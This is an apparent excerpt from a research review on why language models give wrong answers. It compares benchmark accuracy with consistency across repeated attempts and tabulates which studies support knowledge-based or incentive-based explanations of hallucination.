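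The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, so they were wrong on at most 2% to 4%, even if they never abstained. By this measure, the more accurate models do make fewer errors. All five also solved every group of tasks at least once, but on average they solved only 86% of the groups consistently, and the best solved 92%. To count as consistent, a model had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants. Across all 18 models, the share of groups solved at least once exceeded the share solved consistently by 8 to 80 percentage points.

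A small error rate still matters if users cannot tell when an error will occur. If a model is right 97% of the time and its failures are independent, someone who asks 25 easy questions has about an even chance of seeing at least one failure. Zhou and colleagues described the same loss of a predictable safe zone at a much higher error rate.

The tasks are harder for models than easy questions in general, because at least one of five models from 2026 had to fail each original task at least once in four attempts. Visual perception tasks, which Zhou and colleagues' text-only questions did not cover, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less on these tasks than on text. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models made significant progress on the benchmark in six months.

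### Which view each result favours

No result here isolates the effect of training compute, because the developers of most of these models also changed the data or the tuning. Each result can still be evidence for or against a view.

| Result | View it favours |
|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues: accuracy rises with size, hallucination rate does not reliably fall | Knowledge for c, incentives for u |
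| Artificial Analysis: very different hallucination rates among leading models | Incentives |
| Robertson and colleagues: Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with equal knowledge | Incentives |
| Same study: Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters | Knowledge and self-knowledge |
| Same study: GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | Avoidance into error in part, though most of the lost avoidance became correct answers |
| Fan and colleagues: fewer unsupported claims in larger models | Knowledge |
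| Jung and Gonen: Qwen3 up to 14 billion parameters | Self-knowledge |
| Same study: the largest Qwen3 and Llama models | Avoidance into error, unless tuning explains the jump |
| Dasu and colleagues: theoretical impossibilities | Knowledge |
| Same study: equal error rates in the gpt-oss pair | Incentives, weakly, since extra size did not help |
| Zhao and colleagues: longer reasoning | Avoidance into error, but at answer time; the bound supports the importance of knowledge |
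| Kelly and colleagues: few errors on easy tasks | Knowledge |
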